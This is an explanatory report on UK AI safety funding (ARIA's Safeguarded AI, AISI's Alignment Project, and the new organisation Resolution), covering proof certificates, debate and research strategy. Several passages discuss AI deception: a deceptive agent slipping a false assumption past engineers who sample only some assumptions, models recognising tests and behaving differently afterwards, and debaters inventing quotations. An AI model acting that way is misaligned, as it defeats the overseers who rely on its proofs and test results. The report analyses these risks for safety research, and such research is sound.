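A second neural network gives each combination of angle and speed a danger score, much like the certificate for the grid's emergency battery. Suppose the score is at most α wherever the pendulum can start and at least β in every unsafe state, and that it falls on average until the pendulum is well inside the target. Then:

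P(the pendulum reaches the target safely) ≥ 1 − α/β

For example, a score of at most 1 at the start and at least 10 in the unsafe states guarantees a probability of at least 90%, which was the team's goal.

The second network learns its scores from randomly chosen states. The scores could still be wrong between those states, so a separate program checks every state. It divides the possible angles and speeds into a 400 × 400 grid of rectangles. For each rectangle, it calculates limits on the score and its rate of change that hold at every point inside. If the limits on the change are too loose to prove that the score falls, the program divides the rectangle into four and tries again. On a laptop, each check took about 15 seconds, and training needed about three checks on average before one succeeded.

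The method also worked on a model borrowed from financial mathematics. Both examples have only two variables, and the number of rectangles grows very quickly. At the same resolution, a system with four variables would need:

400⁴ = 25.6 billion

Neustroev and colleagues also wanted a 90% guarantee that the pendulum, once in the target, would remain there. This can't be right for their example. They define remaining as never leaving again, and in their model the random pushes continue forever at the same strength. Wherever the pendulum is in the target, there is at least some small chance *p* that a run of pushes will knock it out within the next minute. The chance that it stays for *n* minutes is therefore at most:

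(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This falls towards zero as *n* grows. The theorem assumes that the disturbances vanish at the balance point, but in the pendulum example they don't. A guarantee for a limited time could still hold. The guarantee of reaching the target safely doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require the pendulum to resist the pushes forever.

The program that checked the certificate correctly confirmed that the scores met the required conditions, but people had worked out by hand what those conditions imply. Also putting that reasoning into a proof checker, along with the model of the pendulum, would probably have exposed the mismatch. This is a good argument for ARIA's plan to keep models, specifications and certificates in one formal language.

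### Combining the certificates of many parts

Nobody could certify a whole power grid by dividing its states into rectangles. It is more promising to certify each part separately and then prove that the parts are safe together. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives general rules for doing this. Each author acknowledges an ARIA grant.

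In their approach, each part comes with an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it sends out. Its certificate has to establish two things:

- If the part is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state is also safe.
- If the part is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee.

Suppose a transformer is certified to supply between 225 and 235 volts, and a hospital's equipment is certified as safe on the assumption that it receives between 220 and 240. Any voltage in the first range is also in the second, so engineers can connect the two without checking either one again. If the transformer were certified only to stay between 215 and 235 volts, both certificates would still be correct, but they wouldn't prove that the combination was safe.

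Connections that run in both directions are harder, because two systems that each settle by themselves can disturb each other more and more once connected. A *Lyapunov function* measures how far a system is from its resting point, a bit like stored energy, and falls as the system settles.

Let *x* and *y* be the sizes of the frequency errors in two neighbouring regions of the grid. Each region corrects its own error but also picks up a fraction *k* of its neighbour's:

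dx/dt ≤ −x + ky

dy/dt ≤ −y + kx

Adding these gives:

d(x + y)/dt ≤ −(1 − k)(x + y)

The total error shrinks if *k* is 0.5 but can grow without limit if *k* is 1.2, even though each region is stable when disconnected. Capucci and Myers give a much more general version of this condition. They use a quantity called "slack" to track how much disturbance the parts pass to one another, and the combined proof works if the parts can recover faster than they disturb one another.

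The paper is almost entirely abstract algebra, with no software or experiments, and leaves practical tools to later work. Its rules don't yet cover certificates like the pendulum's, which allow a small probability of failure, but the authors plan to extend them in that direction.

The theory teams appear to be working together, as ARIA had hoped. Capucci and Myers thank Giacobbe, Neustroev and David Corfield for discussions, and ARIA lists Giacobbe and Corfield as leaders of other projects in the programme. One group's method for combining certificates could eventually make another group's certificates useful for larger systems.

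### Getting certificates from ordinary training

Someone still has to find a certificate for each part. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common method of training AI agents can produce one as a by-product. Two of the researchers, Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, lead Safeguarded AI theory projects on closely related subjects, so the programme may well have contributed to the work.

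In reinforcement learning, an agent's *value function* is the total reward it expects from each position, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it spends in a target area that it never leaves, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. Once in the target, it expects:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

If it is certain to arrive in *n* steps, it expects 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Subtracting this from 10 gives a score that falls with every step:

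| Steps from the target | Value | Certificate: 10 − value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.29 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

A checker can use this falling score to confirm that the agent reaches the target. Abate and colleagues proved that this also works when each step has a random outcome, and for much more complicated tasks, such as repeatedly visiting two places while avoiding a third. The method still applies only to tasks that the agent completes with 100% probability.

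The researchers tested the theorem on a maze with 400 squares and a slippery floor, where an agent moves in its chosen direction two-thirds of the time and slips sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, they compared a set of moves that always succeeds with one that sometimes fails. All eight sets that always succeed received valid certificates, and the checker rejected the other eight. PRISM, an established verification program, calculated a success rate of 100% for the sets that received certificates and between 2% and 83% for those that were rejected.

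PRISM can already verify a maze of this size, so the experiment supports the theorem but doesn't let engineers do anything new. The team also calculated the value functions exactly from the known rules of the maze, whereas a real agent would have to estimate them. The next step is to find out whether estimates are accurate enough to serve as certificates in larger systems.

### What a reader can rely on

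The pendulum and the photographs most clearly show the difference between a proof and an experiment. The pendulum's certificate puts the chance of failing to reach the target safely at no more than 10% from any permitted starting position. As with the power grid, that limit is only as reliable as the model, and the team didn't test its model against a physical pendulum.

The photograph study, by contrast, tested AI models that the public could use. Its finding that GPT-4.1 located many of the test images does not depend on an idealised model. The result is a lower limit on what an attacker could do, because someone with several photographs of the same person, or a better prompt, might do better.

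Poor results are much less informative. GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% of the street views within 100 km, but posting such pictures may still be unsafe. The models tested in 2025 are already old, and a newer one might recognise far more of the pictures. The certificate, by contrast, stays valid as long as the controller and the pendulum still match the mathematical model.

### Why counting papers can't settle the argument

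Spending per paper is not a reliable way to compare the funders' effectiveness. Many papers have several funders; the photograph study, for example, also acknowledges the Responsible AI UK programme, and the pendulum study received Dutch funding. Also, Abate and Giacobbe were already publishing work on neural certificates in 2021, so they would probably have written some of their recent papers without ARIA.

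A paper also isn't a unit of safety. What matters is how likely somebody is to use the result, and how much harm that would prevent. Suppose two projects cost £200,000 each. These figures are invented:

| Project | Chance that somebody uses it | Harm it would then prevent | Expected benefit per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph study | 20% | £5 million | £5 |
| Certificate method | 1% | £500 million | £25 |
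| Certificate method, with a more cautious estimate | 0.1% | £500 million | £2.50 |

The certificate method looks five times as good as the photograph study if it has a 1% chance of being useful, but half as good if it has a 0.1% chance. Nobody can measure such a small probability well enough to know which figure is closer.

A useful evaluation of either funder would have to check whether people used the results. For PRIV-LOC, evaluators could ask whether any developer changed how its models respond to personal photographs, and then repeat the test. For the crisis report, they could check whether the government adopted the proposed rules and whether officials corrected false claims faster in the next emergency. For the certificates, they could look for an engineer who has used one on a real machine and compare the machine's failures with the certified limit. ARIA's cybersecurity projects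 should be easier to judge, because the red team will try to break into a verified component every eight weeks.

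## Why the two funders chose differently, and how far they did

All four schemes have funded theory or experiments, and most have funded both. They differ more in what the funder chooses between, who chooses, and how funding can end.

| | Systemic Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £8.5 million announced, £4 million of it for the first phase | £5 million | £27 million, shared with 15 partners | £59 million |
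| Typical award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | About £450,000 on average, if all the money was cash | From about £160,000 for theory to £2.5–3.5 million for cybersecurity |
| What the funder chooses | Separate proposals, with some attention to variety | Separate proposals close to AISI's own research | Separate proposals from many disciplines | Parts of one design |
| Who decides | AISI, with advice from an outside panel | AISI | AISI's researchers make the shortlist and a separate board selects | The programme director proposes and the chief executive approves |
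| What counts as success | Promising directions for larger grants | Results AISI can use | Results somebody can use, and new experts working on alignment | Verified systems that survive attack, and tools others adopt |
| How it can stop | AISI opens no further phase | AISI closes applications | The partners add no money, or end a grant early | The director and chief executive cancel part of it midway |

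### What the law allows

ARIA's Act lets it favour research that will probably fail. If that law explained the funders' choices, ARIA would have funded riskier projects than AISI.

ARIA took a big risk when it committed £59 million to one design. But the Act that governs ARIA can't be why it chose proofs, because its programmes on brain implants and weather observation come under the same Act. AISI has no Act of its own, and nothing in its legal position stopped it from funding mathematics that may never apply to a real model.

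AISI's official role is an even poorer guide to what it funded. In January 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that this role was to build an evidence base on AI risks so that the government could prepare for them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A body with only that job would mostly test models and study how people use them. A theorem can provide useful evidence by showing that a method of supervising AI is bound to fail, but it informs ministers less directly.

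ARIA's record fits better with its own principle that a programme should aim for something unlikely to happen without the agency's help. Once David Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to learn the necessary mathematics anyway, the planned machine-learning organisation no longer met that standard, and ARIA cancelled the £18 million award. But AISI also gave priority in the Challenge Fund to work that wouldn't happen without a grant, so the principle doesn't distinguish the two funders.

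### Directors and panels

A programme steered by one person should have parts that fit together and be able to change quickly, while a panel with many partners should produce more variety and change more slowly. The record fits both predictions well. ARIA wanted 22 theory teams to contribute to a common mathematical language, and it dropped its largest planned award after a few conversations. Dalrymple told ARIA that he appreciated being able to change direction "before the picture is complete". AISI funded 60 projects that don't depend on one another, with money from partners who could each apply their own criteria.

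The two approaches also carry different risks. Suppose a design has five essential parts, and each has an 80% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the whole design works with a probability of:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Now suppose a fund pays for 60 separate projects, each with only a 5% chance of a breakthrough. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, reasoned in a similar way in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. He said that AISI was trying to fund many different bets because nobody knew which might work. He also warned that they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose all 60 projects rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 10% chance of success if it is. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of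 at least one breakthrough falls to:

½ × (1 − 0.9⁶⁰) ≈ 50%

Funding research in eleven disciplines probably makes it less likely that the projects will all fail for the same reason. But these figures overstate the value of the separate projects, because a single breakthrough in learning theory would still leave a lot of work before anyone had a safe AI system, whereas ARIA's five parts would together make something an engineer could use.

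At AISI, as at ARIA, a scientist with strong views helped to shape the research. Debate, which Irving co-invented, takes up a large part of the Alignment Project's agenda. Irving also accepted an interviewer's description of AISI's search for firmer mathematical results as partly a reflection of his own style. Unlike Irving, Dalrymple also had most of the say over which teams won funding.

### When each scheme began

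ARIA published its plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024, and the government announced the Systemic Grants that May, but the two schemes had different aims. ARIA wanted mathematical models of power grids, while AISI wanted to know how courts and clinics would cope with AI.

Timing does explain why both groups of researchers came to rely on AI to do the work. ARIA switched its plans from specialised AI to general-purpose agents between 2024 and 2026. Irving, who does formal verification as a hobby, said in early 2026 that AI agents had become good enough to work on it by themselves only in the previous few weeks.

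That June, Irving and several colleagues launched a research organisation, now called Resolution, that plans to automate much of its work. They said they were starting then because AI agents had become much better at running experiments since late 2025 and advanced models had begun to do original mathematics. Their example of the mathematics was the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A year earlier, the Alignment Project had been looking mainly for human experts.

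### What today's models can teach

Irving, at AISI, has serious doubts about experiments on current models. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that evidence from models below human level may not carry over to models far above it. So the shorthand that AISI pays for experiments and ARIA for mathematics doesn't necessarily mean that AISI's scientists trust such experiments more than ARIA's do.

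One reason is his experience at DeepMind with Sparrow, a chatbot that his team had trained to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they later trained it to write poetry as well, the good behaviour didn't carry over, and it would write racist poems.

Experiments on debate raise a similar problem. Irving described one by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which AI systems debated a story that the judge couldn't read. A tool checked whether the debaters' quotations came from the story. When the researchers turned it off, honesty was still a winning strategy, although a good liar could then have invented quotations. Irving thought the models might have been bad at lying, inclined to tell the truth, or prone to giving themselves away. In any of these cases, the result is weak evidence about debates between models that are more capable and less honest.

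According to 80,000 Hours, Irving sees two other ways to study such models before they exist. Researchers can design a small experiment around a problem they expect later, or they can describe the future system mathematically. A theorist can give an imaginary debater abilities that no current model has, but may imagine the wrong system.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that the right kind of research depends on how far off a risk is. Developers already have safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, so AISI can try to break those safeguards. When AISI began to study AI control, no developer had suitable defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate some and attack those. Irving called alignment "subtler still". His argument helps to explain why an institute best known for testing models also paid for theory.

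Irving and the founders of Safeguarded AI disagreed more about what a proof could cover. Irving said on The Cognitive Revolution that he didn't expect anyone to prove an AI system safe. He hoped for theorems based on plausible assumptions, then experiments to see whether those assumptions seem to hold, with many judgement calls along the way.

His example was *singular learning theory*, which uses geometry to study how models learn. Some of its theorems describe an ideal learner that updates its beliefs perfectly after every piece of data, which is not how companies train language models. Researchers at Timaeus, a non-profit that specialises in the theory, take ideas from the ideal case, add approximations that no theorem supports, and test the result on real language models.

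ARIA's original design also needed assumptions, but they were mostly about the world the AI would act in. Engineers can measure how quickly a grid's battery charges, but measuring whether a neural network learns the way a theorem assumes is much harder. But a certificate for the battery's controller covers only that controller, while a theorem about training could apply to every system developers train that way, including an AI assistant for doctors.

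Irving's views fit ARIA's new programme better than its old one. He considers formal verification important for securing software but doubts that it will contribute much to alignment. He hopes that companies building AI provers will shift some of their effort from mathematics to software. At Google Brain in 2015 and 2016, he worked on AI for proving theorems because he wanted to make the world more secure through verification, and ARIA started funding similar work in 2026.

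### Whether the two bodies divided the work

AISI and ARIA coordinated their work. ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with AISI in the month the Alignment Project began, and Nora Ammann expected the project's mathematical work to complement Safeguarded AI. Charlotte Deane, who leads the research council EPSRC, told the UK government that coordination with AISI was making British AI research more coherent. If the two funders had also agreed to divide the field, we would expect each to have avoided the other's subjects.

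But organisations can do "complementary" work without being separate. The government also calls the work of AISI and the Alan Turing Institute complementary, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, yet AISI gave the Turing one of its Systemic Grants.

The two funders' work also overlapped too much for them to have strictly divided the field. ARIA paid for Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory before AISI asked for research on it. Irving looked for verification experts on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, although verification was ARIA's speciality. Ministers had also promised not to direct ARIA's funding, so they could hardly have assigned it half of the field. The most likely explanation, though only an inference, is that staff at the two bodies knew each other's plans and avoided obvious duplication.

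Coordination may now be harder because, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office while responsibility for research funding has gone to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The address on a September letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee shows that Narayan has a role in both departments, so at least one minister can still follow both subjects.

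### Shared people, money and mathematics

Yoshua Bengio has worked with both funders. ARIA named him as scientific director of Safeguarded AI when it was planning the machine-learning organisation. He is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and he founded LawZero, which won an Alignment Project grant for its Scientist AI.

This overlap is useful because Bengio knows both programmes well and can point out when one has a result that the other needs. But the overlap also adds to the possible conflict of interest over LawZero's grant, because ARIA helped to pay for the fund. There is no evidence that Bengio influenced the award, but outsiders can't tell whether any of ARIA's money went to its scientific director's non-profit.

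Both funders also support mathematics based on the idea that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose an AI multiplies two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and gives the answer *C*. Repeating the calculation in the usual way would take a trillion multiplications. Instead, a checker can choose a random column *r* of 10,000 zeros and ones, and test whether:

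*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes about 300 million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the test fails at least half of the time. After 20 tests, each with a new random column, the chance of missing the mistake is at most:

(½)²⁰ ≈ one in a million

Even 20 tests take less than 1% of the work of repeating the calculation.

Debate and ARIA's proof certificates both rely on a similar gap. Irving has said that debate grew out of research on how to check a calculation done by someone with far more computing power. ARIA's 2026 thesis recommends a paper on AI models that prove their own answers correct. Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the paper, is an adviser to the Alignment Project.

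### Why ARIA depends on alignment research

Under ARIA's new plan, AI agents do most of the modelling and proving. The proof checker should catch false proofs, but people still have to examine the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs.

If a team of agents builds a model of the power grid with 5,000 assumptions and engineers can check 200 of them at random, a false assumption that an agent included deliberately has a 96% chance of going unnoticed. The interfaces ARIA is funding should help people find honest mistakes, but a deceptive agent would try to make its false assumption look unimportant.

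The risk is smaller for a firewall with a one-page specification, because engineers can read the whole page. The risk will grow if ARIA moves on to power grids and scientific models, as it hopes to. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA says it is monitoring how well alignment methods keep working as AI improves. One of its open questions is whether to assume that the most advanced models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

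Some of the research that AISI funds could help answer this. For example, a team in Tübingen is studying whether models can recognise tests. If models can, ARIA's agents might behave well during trials and differently afterwards. ARIA also lists scalable oversight, the problem that debate is meant to solve, among the capabilities it wants. Two agents could debate whether an assumption about the grid is true, with an engineer as the judge.

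However, debate isn't ready for this. In early 2026, Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that a 2025 paper on obfuscated arguments contained a flaw and that a revision was coming soon. He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant the one on prover-estimator debate, so its theorem may be less secure than it first appeared. In June, he said that there was still no good solution to the problem of arguments whose flaws neither side can find.

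### Resolution

Irving left AISI in 2026. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute. When Tom Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 29 June, he was chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit he had cofounded that month under the name Sequent.

Two of the other founders, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, came from AISI's Alignment Team. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Most of the remaining founders came from Timaeus. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, and it aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

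In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, the full amount is about £120 million, which is twice the budget of Safeguarded AI and more than four times that of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that this is its largest ever AI safety grant.

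Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. AISI took almost seven months from opening applications to announcing its Alignment Project awards, but it had to choose among more than 800 proposals, while Coefficient Giving was considering one organisation with well-known founders.

Resolution wants stronger reasons to expect that an AI will behave well in situations where nobody can test it. It plans to combine experiments with several kinds of theory, including learning theory and scalable oversight. It hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees under simplifying assumptions and to bring real training closer to those assumptions, but it doesn't aim to prove the guarantees for neural networks.

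Resolution's founders think theory will make research easier to automate. AI agents can produce far more ideas than people can check, and proofs and experiments are two different ways to reject bad ones. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good. An experiment that keeps all the good ideas and rejects 90% of the bad ones leaves about 109, of which about 9% are good. If a mathematical check also keeps the good ideas and rejects 90% of the remaining bad ones, about 20 are left, and half of them are good.

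This works much less well if both checks miss the same mistakes. Resolution also admits that choosing the right theorem to prove takes judgement, much of which AI still lacks, and that automation may not succeed in time. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a group of theorists who joined later wrote that they didn't want their move to count as an endorsement of all Resolution's other work. They hoped it would avoid automation research that might make AI more capable in general.

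After leaving AISI, Irving and his colleagues made theory the centre of their new organisation, Resolution. They might have dropped it if AISI's position in government had been the main reason for its interest in theory, so their choice is rough evidence that the scientists' own beliefs led AISI to fund it. The institute's position seems to have had more influence on how it spent the money, because the scientists changed their approach once they left. Irving described AISI's alignment work to 80,000 Hours as a bet on building up the field, which meant paying outsiders and recruiting people from other disciplines. Resolution will do most of its research itself and rely more on machines.

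Their departure may be another reason AISI didn't open a second round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. It would have been hard to run one just after losing the chief scientist and the person who had led operations for the first. Resolution plans to use a small part of its $160 million for grants to outside researchers, so some of the theorists AISI brought into the field may apply there next.
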